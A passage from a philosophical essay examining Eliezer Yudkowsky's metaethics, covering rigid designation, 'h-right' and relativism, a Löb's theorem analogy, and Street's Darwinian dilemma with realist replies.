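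Under the third formula, we judge an act by whether anyone died, whether people are happy, and so on, not by what anyone wants. The drugged man's victim is dead and nothing else about the situation makes up for it, so the killing is not right.

| Formula | Is it right for the drugged man to kill? | Reason | Is slavery right, as an undrugged slaveholder uses the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants in the situation | Yes | He wants to kill | Yes, if he wants to keep slaves |
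| What we actually want, held fixed | No | We do not want people killed | Yes, if he and others like him want slavery |
| What satisfies F | No | Someone dies for no good reason | No, if there are arguments that would persuade him |

Yudkowsky accepts the third formula. In his terms, F is a one-place function, because it evaluates a situation without anyone first specifying whose values to use. The drugged man might well kill someone, but Yudkowsky says that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

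We could improve the second formula by making it refer to what we would want after hearing every good argument. It might then give the same answer as the third about slavery as well. But the second would still make the killing wrong because of what we would want, while the third makes it wrong because of what happens to the victim.

One might object that F also refers to what we would want, since it includes the arguments that would sway us. Yudkowsky can reply that F contains the rules for accepting or rejecting arguments, and that we could in principle state those rules without mentioning the person who follows them, just as we could state Fred's standard of attractiveness without mentioning Fred.

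### Two routes to one computation

Yudkowsky also answers Moore's open-question argument. He distinguishes asking why 2 + 2 = 4 from asking why 4 = 4. "Why was it right to press the button?" is like the first question, since the answer may involve a long chain of consequences. "Why is happiness good?" is more like the second, because the standard being applied already includes happiness. The brain answers so quickly that there seems to be nothing to explain.

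In programming, a pointer tells the computer where to find something, and two pointers can lead to the same place. Yudkowsky says that the phrase "that big function" and the word "right" lead to the same computation. Someone with perfect knowledge could replace both expressions in the sentence "that big function is right" with the full computation, leaving the statement A = A.

Naturalists had made a similar reply about water and H2O, but Yudkowsky also explains why the question seems open. In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he says that even if somebody wrote out the correct function, you would still wonder whether it was really right, because you can't recognise the workings of your own brain in a description of them. Likewise, an exact description of how your visual cortex responds to blue would not look blue to you.

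This is a good reply to Moore, because it explains why the question would seem open even if Yudkowsky is correct. But the question would also seem open if F were replaced with a description of a quite different function. The fact that it seems open therefore gives us no reason to think that F is the function we mean.

### Fairness and the stone tablet

*By Which It May Be Judged* restates the theory using a simpler concept, fairness. Three people find a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each have a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He says that in a case this simple, fairness is the procedure of dividing equally, and applying it to one pie and three people gives a third each.

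Yudkowsky objects that defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular, like defining an invented word, "fzeem", as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. Mathematicians use axioms to make clear that they are talking about numbers, and he thinks the idea of equal division plays a similar role in talk about fairness.

The essay also responds to a speech by Death, a character in one of Terry Pratchett's novels, who says that if you ground the universe to powder, you would not find one atom of justice. Yudkowsky answers that if one heap has two apples and another has three, the product of the two numbers is 6, although you would never find a 6 by grinding up the apples.

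He then argues that morality could not have been a physical thing anyway. If rightness depended on a stone tablet inscribed with the moral law, someone could make it right to kill babies by carving new words. We don't think any rearrangement of matter could make it right, so Yudkowsky concludes that what is right is a logical matter.

But water would still be H2O however we rearranged the matter in the universe, and that is not a truth of logic, and chemists had to discover it. Parfit also thought that no physical change could alter the basic moral truths, and he did not think of them as the output of a function in human brains. The tablet is a problem for anyone who says that physical facts about an object or a god make killing babies wrong, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's alternative is correct.

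Error theorists would say that this kind of rightness is too weak to be what people meant by the word. The online reference site Arbital, which covered Yudkowsky's ideas among other topics, later published *Rescuing the utility function*, a page that defends keeping the word by comparing rightness with heat. When scientists learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, nobody had to conclude that hot water isn't hot.

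The Arbital page recognises that many people want rightness to be a basic property that would compel any sufficiently intelligent being who knew about it. But it suggests that someone who had never debated metaethics would not require this, and that someone raised to think of rightness as a logical function would not be disappointed. Joyce expects people to react differently, and neither prediction comes with much evidence. The page also concedes that the argument is in a sense circular, because it relies on the idea that we *should* keep the concept of what we should do. Someone who had already given up that concept would have no reason to be persuaded.

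### Chappell's reading

Chappell thought that Yudkowsky's theory would be clearer if we separated what "right" says from how the word came to say it. On this reading:

1. "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like love, friendship and people staying alive.
2. The word has this meaning because X, Y and Z are what the speaker values, or would value after some suitable idealisation.

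The speaker's values therefore determine what the word "right" refers to, but a speaker who calls an act right is talking about love and friendship, not about their own desires. Chappell compared this with philosopher Mark Schroeder's view that our reasons come from the content of our desires, not from the fact that we have them.

On this reading, we speak truly when we say that it is wrong for the drugged man to kill. When he says "killing is right", however, his word "right" refers to whatever his new values pick out. Chappell concludes that the man's statement is true in his slightly different language, and that he and we are talking past each other.

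Yudkowsky was at first unwilling to describe his theory in terms of rigid designation. He said that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has not made a false claim, and that he, Yudkowsky, cared about fairness itself, whatever people call it. Some readers replied that he had misunderstood rigid designation, since a speaker can use a word rigidly even if others use it for something else.

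Chappell then explained that he was using rigid designation only to show how desires could fix what moral words refer to without being what those words are about. Yudkowsky said this sounded good, but asked for a version that did not use reference, since he wanted to know what reference itself consists of. He preferred to say that there is a story about how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

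Another participant complained that Chappell's summary left out the computation. On this view, "right" stands for a process of working through our conflicting intuitions and arguments, rather than for "promotes X, Y and Z", which is only what the process might eventually produce. Similarly, you can fully understand the phrase "the millionth digit of pi" without knowing which digit it is.

This correction seems fair, because it explains how a person could use the word "right" competently and still be badly mistaken about what is right. Chappell replied that the correction leaves the structure of the theory unchanged. He said the computation allows for more error, but the speaker's own make-up still determines which computation the word stands for.

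### Moral functionalism, and what is new

Other philosophers had already suggested that moral words get their meaning from a large body of attitudes and arguments that nobody has fully stated. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) restate a theory they had been developing since the 1990s, which holds that moral words get their meaning from "folk morality", the network of beliefs people use when they think about right and wrong.

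Folk morality has three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect ordinary facts with moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal clauses connect moral claims with each other. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, such as the claim that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

We can use these clauses to define moral words without using other moral words. Suppose that folk morality contained only the following claims: torturing people for fun is wrong; if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to pay someone else to do it; and people tend to avoid what they believe is wrong. We replace "wrong" with "has property P" throughout. An act is then wrong if and only if it has the property P that makes all three claims true. For the whole of folk morality, which contains many moral words, the definition of "right" is:

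*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *y* has *x*ᵢ and T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Here T is folk morality with each moral word replaced by a variable, and *x*ᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness".

Jackson and Pettit think this explains how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism point out that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, and its defenders try to explain away the intuition that this is wrong. If they could explain away every such conflict with intuition, they would have nothing left to prove.

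Present-day folk morality contains prejudices and contradictions, so Jackson and Pettit base their definitions on "mature folk morality", which is what would remain after we dealt with these problems. Yudkowsky similarly holds that our present values only approximate F. Jackson and Pettit allow that there may turn out to be several mature moralities, in which case some moral disputes would be merely verbal.

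The two theories differ over where the standard comes from. Folk morality is a set of beliefs that a community shares, so one man who takes a pill does not change it. Yudkowsky starts from what happens in an individual brain, and needs a further argument that other people's brains compute much the same function. Jackson and Pettit also make the link with behaviour part of what moral words mean, whereas F evaluates an act by what happens to people, regardless of whether anyone feels moved to do it.

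Rigidification was not new either. In 1980, Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone had discussed it as a way for theories that define moral words by our responses to avoid implying that different things would have been right if we had responded differently. But on such a theory, an act is still right because of how we actually respond to it. F does not mention our responses, so Yudkowsky can say that the child's survival makes it right to press the button. He also includes the procedure for weighing new arguments in what "right" stands for, and he explains why rightness feels like a property of the act itself by describing how a planning system works.

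This does not remove Lewis's doubt, because people in a world where humans had evolved to love seasickness would be just as confident in their own use of "right". Yudkowsky accepts this but refuses to take it as a reason to call our own standard "h-right". He would say that seasickness would still be bad in that world, and that its inhabitants would be asking a different question.

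## The term "h-right" and the charge of relativism

Yudkowsky's readers invented the term "h-right", in which the h stands for "human", but they modelled it on his own notation. In *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?* (August 2008), he put "p-" in front of the words Pebblesorters use to judge things and used the ordinary words for human judgements. For example, Pebblesorters p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and doing so is not p-arbitrary, because 19 is p-correct and 38 is not.

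Yudkowsky asks whether human morality is arbitrary. He calls an act arbitrary if you would expect it to have a justification and it has none. By that test, sorting pebbles is arbitrary. A Pebblesorter would say that music is p-pointless, since it doesn't help anyone sort. Yudkowsky thinks both species could accept all of these statements and still act differently. He chooses the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". He says humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, and he denies being a relativist.

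Yvain, one of the readers who suggested the new term, asked why Yudkowsky contrasted "p-ought" with "ought" rather than "h-ought". With the h added, Yudkowsky would be choosing the human perspective because it is h-right, not because it is human, which sounds much less convincing. Another reader proposed keeping "right" for the stronger kind of morality that realists believe in and using "h-right" for Yudkowsky's standard.

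Yudkowsky replied in *No License To Be Human*, on 20 August 2008, that he had deliberately avoided the term "h-right". Some later readers still attributed it to him. In the 2011 discussion with Chappell, one participant wrote that Yudkowsky had defined certain things as "h-right", meaning right from the human mind's frame of reference. Another reader remembered him introducing "h-right" for what humans value and then seeming to declare that whatever is h-right is right. That reader found the step baffling and soon stopped reading. Yudkowsky did not take that step, because he did not start from h-rightness.

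### Why Yudkowsky rejected the term

If someone asks why you should pull a child out of a river, you can answer that she will otherwise die and that she could have a happy life. If you answer that saving her is h-right, you seem to be adding that humans approve of it. Yudkowsky thinks this approval helps explain why people save children but isn't part of the reason they should.

In a later exchange on LessWrong, he said that if human responses were part of what made it right to save a baby, he would be a relativist. He would then have to accept that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

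The term might also suggest that every species should do whatever it is built to value. Under that moral rule, the Pebblesorter should finish its heap while the child drowns. Yudkowsky says only that the Pebblesorter p-should finish it. He makes the same point about humans in the title of his essay, since he doesn't think being human gives anyone a licence to do anything.

Yudkowsky takes a similar view of natural selection. A fatally wounded gazelle goes on feeling pain that can no longer help it survive. Gazelles never evolved a way to numb this pain, because natural selection favours only what spreads genes. Human values came from the same process, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to conclude that we ought to spread our genes. The origin of our values can explain why we have them without justifying what we do.

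### Three systems of arithmetic

*No License To Be Human* supports this distinction with an analogy from mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Yudkowsky compares three systems:

- PA proves statements such as 2 + 2 = 4 from its axioms, without any general claim that what it proves is true.
- PA+1 has the same axioms, plus the claim that whatever PA proves is true.
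- Self-PA has the same axioms, plus the claim that whatever Self-PA itself proves is true.

PA+1 can prove some things that PA cannot, such as that PA will never prove 1 = 2. Self-PA looks like a small further step, but it can prove every statement, including false ones. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. To see why, let L be the sentence "If Self-PA can prove L, then 1 = 2." (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.)

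1. Suppose Self-PA can prove L. Then it can also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. From these two results it can prove that 1 = 2.
2. Self-PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1. So it can prove "If Self-PA can prove L, then Self-PA can prove that 1 = 2."
3. Self-PA includes the claim that whatever it proves is true. So it can prove "If Self-PA can prove L, then 1 = 2."
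4. That sentence is L. So Self-PA can prove L, and by step 1 it can prove that 1 = 2.

PA+1 avoids this result because it vouches only for PA, not for itself.

Someone who saves the child because she would otherwise die is like PA, since he applies a standard without saying anything about its reliability. Someone who also believes, on reflection, that the standard is reliable is like PA+1. Someone who thinks his moral conclusions must be correct because they are his is like Self-PA. He would have the same justification for any conclusion, so he could never discover that he had made a mistake. Yudkowsky wants readers to understand that he uses human moral standards but doesn't think they are guaranteed to be correct because they are human or because they are his.

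The analogy with Löb's theorem is a good warning against that mistake, but the mathematics only partly applies. The theorem applies to formal systems that can describe and check their own proofs, and nobody has shown that moral thinking is such a system. A fanatic whose moral code includes the claim that it is infallible might be consistent, but his reasoning would be circular.

The analogy also doesn't show that anything is wrong with the term "h-right". Logicians often say that a statement is "provable in PA" to distinguish PA from other systems, without committing themselves to the view that PA is sound. Someone could likewise use "h-right" to identify a standard without claiming that anything is justified because the standard is human.

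Yvain found the proof hard to follow but thought he understood it, and he still had his objections. He preferred PA to Self-PA because PA corresponds better to real-world arithmetic, but he couldn't see a similar reason to prefer Yudkowsky's moral standard to the alternatives.

### The case for using the term

One argument for the term is that humans and Pebblesorters are in symmetrical positions. Yudkowsky wrote that humans happen to be the sort of beings who do good, and that this is a "moral miracle", not the justification for having fun instead of sorting pebbles. A reader wrote a Pebblesorter version, in which they happen to be the sort of beings who do p-good, and this is a p-moral miracle, not the p-justification for sorting pebbles instead of having fun. If Yudkowsky's account is correct, both statements are true.

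An outside observer would notice that one standard concerns lives and the other numbers, but could not tell from the structure of the two arguments which difference matters. Calling one standard "right" and the other "p-right" makes the human position look privileged when, on this view, each species has an equally good argument by its own standard.

Yvain suggests that a belief is absolutely true if people choose it because it corresponds to reality, and relatively true if they choose it for some other reason. "Carrots taste bad" is true according to Yvain's opinions, but only Yvain has a reason to consult them. He thinks Yudkowsky's standard is similarly relative, because only a human would choose it from all the possible standards.

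He thinks the standard isn't objective just because it never mentions humans. Suppose a baseball umpire settles difficult calls by doing whatever benefits the Yankees. A second umpire always follows Rulebook X, in which he has written "Do whatever benefits the Yankees." Following a rulebook doesn't make him any more objective than the first umpire.

The umpires seem biased because Rulebook X doesn't fit the idea we already have of a fair rulebook. It is harder to say what Yudkowsky's standard is biased against. It doesn't tell anyone to favour human beings, since it also counts other sentient lives and could require a human to make sacrifices for an animal or an alien. So the comparison is unfair to what the standard requires, though it is fairer about why we use it, since Yudkowsky agrees that a mind built differently would use another.

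In the earlier discussion, the same critic had objected that Yudkowsky's method would make it impossible to be a relativist about anything. On a spaceship travelling at about 98% of the speed of light, one year passes while five years pass on Earth. Einstein concluded that elapsed time is relative to a frame of reference. We could avoid saying this by defining "time" as time on Earth. The crew would then be wrong to say that one year had passed, and we could explain that they meant one "s-year". We would have stopped calling time relative without learning anything new about it.

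Yudkowsky told another critic that he regards moral relativism as incoherent. If whatever anyone wanted were right, he said, that would itself be a non-relative ethical theory. But this isn't a good answer to the spaceship example, because Einstein's theory also holds for everyone and still implies that elapsed time is relative.

### Why nobody says "h-prime"

A better defence of Yudkowsky compares "right" with "prime". Human interests explain why we have a word for prime numbers, but we don't say that 7 is "h-prime". One reader argued that calling Yudkowsky a relativist about morality because Pebblesorters care about primality is like calling him a relativist about primality because humans care about morality.

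Another reader asked us to imagine a being that believes any statement written in yellow. We might call yellow writing "y-evidence", but "evidence" already refers to things like fingerprints and experiments, so we wouldn't rename those "h-evidence" to be fair to this being.

These comparisons show that a word can have a human history without being about humans. They are less helpful on whether our standard has any special claim to be followed. We and the Pebblesorters mean the same property when we talk about primes, so that case involves no rival property. The being that trusts yellow writing will eventually come to harm, for example when it reads in yellow that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. But a Pebblesorter that ignores the drowning child need not suffer any such setback, and may finish its heap as planned.

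Yudkowsky has a stronger reply to the comparison with time. Physicists have an exact rule for converting the time measured on the ship into the time measured on Earth. No such rule converts a judgement about a drowning child into one about a heap of 13. This supports his claim that rightness and p-rightness are two properties, not one seen from two points of view.

A relativist can respond that h-right and its counterparts in other species do have something in common, since each is what its species ultimately uses to decide what to do. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky and other relativists differ largely in how they define "morality". The others use the word for whatever standard would compel an agent after full reflection, while Yudkowsky uses it only for the one that would compel humans. But the other relativists' usage has the advantage that it doesn't assume all humans share a single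 standard.

### Harman's relativism

Gilbert Harman defended an openly relativist view in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He compared moral judgements with judgements of size. A dog may be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. Harman thought that a judgement that someone ought to do something likewise makes sense only in relation to an agreement or shared understanding. He analysed this "ought" as a four-place predicate:

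Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means that agent *A* ought to do an act of type *D*, given considerations *C* and motivating attitudes *M*. In ordinary conversation we rarely mention *M*, because we assume the speaker, the audience and the agent share those attitudes.

Harman imagined beings from outer space who have no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thought it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We could still regard them as dreadful enemies and try to destroy them.

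The term "h-right" would make explicit what Harman thinks we usually leave unsaid, although his relativism doesn't divide neatly by species. He thought moral agreements arose from implicit bargaining between people with different amounts of power, so different human groups could have different moralities. Such bargaining would explain why most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help. Everyone benefits from an agreement not to harm one another, but the rich and strong have less to gain from a strong duty to help.

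Harman and Yudkowsky agree that some minds would have no reason of their own to spare us. Harman would not say that the Pebblesorter ought to save the child, but Yudkowsky would, because his "should" doesn't imply that the agent has any motive to comply. Joyce's murderer, whom we condemn although he cares nothing for our rules, makes Yudkowsky's usage seem more natural. But Harman could reply, much as Joyce does, that when we blame the murderer we assume he had a reason to stop.

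### Chappell's third objection

Chappell reads Yudkowsky as saying that preferences only determine which things "right" stands for. Chappell's third objection was that preferences shouldn't do even that. He thought that if they are the wrong kind of thing for moral claims to be about, they are also the wrong kind of thing to explain why "right" stands for promoting, say, love or friendship instead of prime heaps.

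The comparison with "water" isn't an entirely reassuring reply to the charge of relativism, even if something about speakers has to determine what any word refers to. The people of Twin Earth use "water" for a different liquid, XYZ, and haven't overlooked anything in doing so. But if a community used "right" for whatever produced the most prime heaps, and let children drown as a result, Chappell would say that it had made a mistake about what there is reason to do.

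He therefore needs something other than preferences to connect the word with the correct standard. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever there is most reason to do. The Pebblesorters could also have a word for this and apply it to the wrong things. But this definition helps only if there are facts about reasons that don't depend on what any agent cares about. If there are none, the word would refer to nothing, and Chappell would accept Mackie's error theory. His objection therefore has much more force for someone who already finds non-naturalism plausible than for someone who doesn't.

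### Whether Yudkowsky is a relativist

Yudkowsky is not a relativist in the usual sense. On his account, letting the child drown is wrong whether a human or a Pebblesorter does it, and it would still be wrong if every human wanted her to drown. His account is relative in a different way, because the speaker's make-up determines which standard "right" refers to, and no neutral argument favours that standard over the Pebblesorters'. The table compares his account with the positions of Harman and Chappell.

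| Question | Harman | Yudkowsky | Chappell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong of the Pebblesorter to let the child drown? | The judgement does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Could killing be right if everyone wanted to kill? | Yes, relative to their agreement | No | No |
| Do the speaker's values help determine what "right" stands for? | Moral claims are partly about shared attitudes | Yes, on Chappell's reading | No |
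| Does the Pebblesorter have a reason to save the child, whatever it values? | No | No | Yes |

Readers also disagreed about what the general public would call Yudkowsky's view. One argued that ordinary people expect moral facts to have authority over every mind and would call anything less relativism. Yudkowsky replied that ordinary people believe it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water gourd, and that they start talking about mysterious moral forces only after a lot of bad philosophy. Another reader thought that the public takes relativism to mean that nobody can be mistaken about morality, a position Yudkowsky rejects. None of the three offered survey evidence.

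People can use "h-right" simply to make clear which standard they mean, whatever the public would call Yudkowsky's view. His objection is to giving "h-right" as the reason for saving the child.

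## Whether moral knowledge can come only from minds like ours

In reply to lukeprog's question on LessWrong, *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011), Chappell said he wanted a theory on which nobody's preferences help determine what "right" stands for. Another participant, komponisto, answered that no theory could give him that.

komponisto did not think Chappell had misread Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had blamed much of the resistance to his theory on readers who confused two levels, as in his discussion of Löb's theorem. komponisto could tell the levels apart and still found the theory too close to relativism to satisfy people who worry about relativism. But the alternative, an "adequately objective" metaethics, was impossible. The minds of complex agents such as humans are the only places in the universe that hold information about morality. And there are many possible minds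 from which nobody could extract the same information, including Pebblesorters and "paperclippers", imaginary agents that want only to make paperclips.

This is too brief to be a complete argument. A fuller version might run:

1. Only the minds of complex agents, such as humans, hold information about morality.
2. There are many possible minds from which nobody could extract the same information.
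3. If only minds hold information about morality, there are no moral facts beyond what minds hold.
4. If there are no moral facts beyond what minds hold, and different minds hold different things, then particular minds settle which standard is the moral one.
5. A metaethics on which particular minds settle this is not adequately objective.
6. So no metaethics is adequately objective.

komponisto states 1, 2 and 6, and the other steps connect them. Step 2 matters because if every possible mind held the same information, morality could depend on minds and still be the same for everyone, as Korsgaard hopes. Chappell accepts step 5.

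Step 3 is the weak step. Nothing now records whether the number of trilobites alive at a given moment was odd or even, but it was one or the other. komponisto could reply that trilobites were physical things, whereas nobody can say what a moral fact outside all minds would be. But non-naturalists think moral facts, like facts about numbers, are not stored anywhere. To rule that out, komponisto would need to argue against non-naturalism rather than assume in step 3 that it is false.

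### Having, learning and existing

The word "information" makes it easy to run together three claims about a Pebblesorter:

- Its own values do not contain the information that humans call moral.
- It could not learn this information from any evidence.
- There are no moral facts beyond what some mind contains.

A Pebblesorter could learn about human morality even though its values, almost by definition, contain nothing about rescuing children. A marine biologist's values contain nothing about the anatomy of squid either, but she learns about it by dissecting them. If a Pebblesorter studied us closely enough, its memory would hold the information that its values lack, and someone could then extract that information from the Pebblesorter.

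Yudkowsky's own position conflicts with the claim that some minds could never gain moral knowledge. He wrote that he would expect any logically omniscient reasoner to agree that human morality is not arbitrary. Such a reasoner knows every truth of logic and mathematics, so it knows the outputs of F, the function that he thinks "right" stands for. It would still have to find out which function humans mean by "right", but it could do that by observing them, without sharing their values.

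Whether there are moral facts that no mind contains is a separate question. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that he will find no star or mountain that computes the rightness function. But a question can have an answer that nothing has computed, as with the digits of pi that no person or machine will ever work out. Yudkowsky's comparison of moral intuitions with axioms, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, suggests the same. A few axioms are enough to specify that we are talking about numbers, and there are far more truths about numbers than people have thought of. If the comparison holds, human minds could determine what morality is about without containing all the answers to moral questions.

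komponisto in fact allows for something similar. Chappell had complained that Yudkowsky's theory makes people infallible about their own fundamental values, and komponisto answered that an agent's introspection is imperfect, so it can be mistaken about what its terminal values are. A person can therefore have the information in her head without knowing it, much as she can carry a gene without knowing it.

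### How long a description of morality would be

The 2011 argument is partly right, in that a mind picked at random is very unlikely to share our values. The description length of a standard is the number of bits (binary digits) in the shortest computer program that applies it. The Pebblesorters' standard has a short program. It divides the number of pebbles by every smaller number above 1 and rejects the heap if any division leaves no remainder. Human values, if Yudkowsky is right about them, would need a very long program.

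Suppose we chose a mind's values by tossing a coin for each bit of the program. The chance of getting a particular *n*-bit program is 1 in 2ⁿ. The lengths in this table are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Standard | Illustrative length | Chance of getting it by tossing coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heaps should be prime | 200 bits | 1 in a 61-digit number |
| Only pleasure matters | 2,000 bits | 1 in a 603-digit number |
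| A long list of human values | 1,000,000 bits | 1 in a 301,030-digit number |

All three chances are tiny, but the third is vastly smaller than the others. The true lengths would depend partly on the programming language, though switching languages can add at most the length of a program that translates one into the other.

However, species don't evolve their feelings purely by chance. Those that raise their young and exchange favours face some of the same problems we do, and may evolve some of the same feelings. Yudkowsky thought compassion might be common among evolved species, and laughter probably much rarer.

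The argument also weakens if morality is simple, for example if only pleasure matters. A program that could recognise pleasure in any brain might be long, but a hedonist like Sinhababu thinks we learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, not from a program. Any creature that feels pleasure could then have the basic moral information, even if it was very unlike us and lacked our sense of humour or our ideas about fairness.

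Simplicity alone would not make a standard easy to identify as the moral one, because the rule about prime heaps is even simpler. If the correct moral standard were simple, an alien that had worked through every short program would have it on its list but would still have to tell it apart from the rest.

### What an alien could find out by studying us

Even a very long description is not too long to learn. A single long novel takes up more than a million bits after compression, and a Pebblesorter anthropologist could read thousands of them, along with our laws, letters and court records. It could also watch people change their minds in arguments and, with good enough instruments, examine our brains.

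An alien might not need to visit Earth to learn our values. If it knew the laws of physics and the state of the early universe, it could simulate our evolution and see what the resulting species valued. Describing those laws, that early state and our location might take much less information than listing all our values. Our location would add only about 80 bits, enough to pick out one planet among a trillion trillion. If chance events affected our history, however, the simulation would produce many different species, and the alien would need more information to identify ours.

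Suppose the alien learns to predict what human beings would approve of after any amount of argument. On Yudkowsky's account, it now knows a great deal about what is right, even if it doesn't care. Chappell would say that it knows only what humans value. An anthropologist who learns that a society approves of slavery has not learned that slavery is right, and the alien is in the same position with respect to us.

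Yudkowsky has a better argument than komponisto's for starting with human minds. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalls that he once believed he had no information about morality, because evolution had built his brain and he didn't trust evolution. He hoped somebody would build a superintelligent machine to work out the answer.

Yudkowsky later saw that the machine would need a procedure for learning about morality, and that he had no way to choose one. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has no reason to think that one method will reveal it sooner than another. He adapts an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If a man thinks that "beavers" are pure white animals that live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, he doesn't have false beliefs about beavers, because he isn't thinking about beavers. In the same way, a person must get something right about morality before he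 can be wrong about the rest. Yudkowsky concluded that he had to accept some of his own responses as a starting point, such as that joy is better than sorrow, other things being equal, though he could later use the others to criticise any one of them.

This argument is persuasive about enquiry, but it applies to every subject. Yudkowsky points out that science, too, grew out of an instinctive notion of truth, and nobody infers that electrons exist only in minds. He then asks what would make something a morality if it could never appeal to humans. He thinks it would be no more a morality than a stone tablet that commanded murder without giving a reason. One reader objected that this confuses two worries, since a standard could be unknown to us without being arbitrary. The same reader thought the contents of our DNA were as arbitrary as the writing on the tablet, because we discover both rather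 than choose them.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A realist who rejects the 2011 argument still has to explain how creatures like us could know about moral facts that don't depend on us. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that no realist can explain this. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

She begins with the influence of natural selection. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. We can easily state the opposite judgements, for example that a person's help is a reason to harm him. Creatures who lived by these would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

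Street doesn't claim that people inherit moral beliefs. She thinks our ancestors inherited more basic tendencies to feel that a situation called for some response, and that these tendencies later shaped the judgements people put into words. Had we evolved to be more like social insects, we might have thought of our own survival as good only so far as it was useful to the community. She admits that her evolutionary story is speculative in its details. The dilemma then runs as follows:

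1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Either this influence is related to the realist's independent truths about value, or it isn't.
3. If it isn't, our judgements could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of them are probably false.
4. If it is, the realist must say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
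5. That is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one.
6. So the realist must accept either an implausible scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

For step 3, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. She would have to be very lucky to land there. One could object that people also reflect on their values, as a sailor uses a compass to correct her course. Street answers that we can reflect on a value only by relying on other values. If evolution pushed all of them in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, the values we relied on would be as distorted as the ones we were trying to correct.

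For steps 4 and 5, Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should look after their children. On what she calls the tracking account, the judgement is true, and perceiving such truths was useful to our ancestors. Parfit had suggested that natural selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. On the "adaptive link" account, the judgement spread because it got parents to feed and protect their children, roughly as a reflex gets you to pull your hand off a hot surface. Street prefers this explanation partly because it is simpler, since it accounts for the judgement without supposing any independent truths about value.

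In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends tracking and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Most realists who have answered Street, however, concede her point about tracking, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. A parent who feeds her children because she thinks she must is more likely to have surviving children, whether or not her belief is true.

The difficulty also arises for naturalists like Boyd, though at a different point. If goodness consists in satisfying human needs, then creatures who noticed what was good would have noticed where to find food and friends, which is useful. But evolution presumably also influenced our readiness to believe that goodness consists in satisfying human needs.

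### Explaining the match by a third factor

Several realists have answered Street by looking for a third factor that explains both why we hold certain beliefs about value and why those beliefs are true. The beliefs and the facts could then agree without either affecting the other, as two clocks can when the same person set them both.

According to Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Enoch's version assumes that survival is good. Natural selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive. If survival is good, those things tend to be good too, so our beliefs about value will often be true even though evolution did not respond to value itself. Erik Wielenberg, an American philosopher, holds that creatures that can reason have certain rights because they can reason, and that the same ability leads them to believe they have rights.

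Skarsaune thinks that evolution got us to value useful things mainly by making them pleasant. Individuals who took pleasure in nutritious food, sex, the welfare of their children and social status within their group pursued these more vigorously and left more offspring. People then tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, the things that evolution led us to value usually are good, because they are pleasant. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony", a term he takes from Enoch. On this account, evolution made certain activities pleasant, and so good, at the same time as it made us value them, rather than helping us to detect values that were already there.

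Skarsaune then considers what follows if pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad. We would have no more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, or the pain of hitting ourselves with a hammer would be no reason not to do it. Many of our beliefs about value would then be false, and a theory that implied this would be accurate. Skarsaune does not say whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, but he thinks that realism gives an acceptable result either way.

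Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it has no inclination to make it stop. If so, a creature might enjoy its pains and seek them out, and the realist would have to say they were bad for it anyway. If not, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, and realism about pain is false.

Skarsaune replies that Street uses the phrase "taking it to count in favour" of relief for several different states, from simply disliking a sensation to believing that it is bad. An animal with no concepts can be in pain, so pain doesn't require any belief about badness. It may well require dislike, but Parfit and Thomas Nagel both say something like this and are realists about pain's badness. This reply seems right. If dislike is part of pain, then pain's badness is a fact about minds, but it doesn't depend on anyone disapproving of pain.

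A bigger problem is that the pleasure mechanism may cover only part of morality. Skarsaune mentions three evolved tendencies that don't seem to work through pleasure: returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruism, and treating outsiders worse than one's own group. He argues that these influence our beliefs less, since Christian ethics rejects retaliation, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people he knows reject favouring the in-group. But a tendency can strongly influence most people even if some moralists oppose it, and he accepts that this part of his case is inconclusive.

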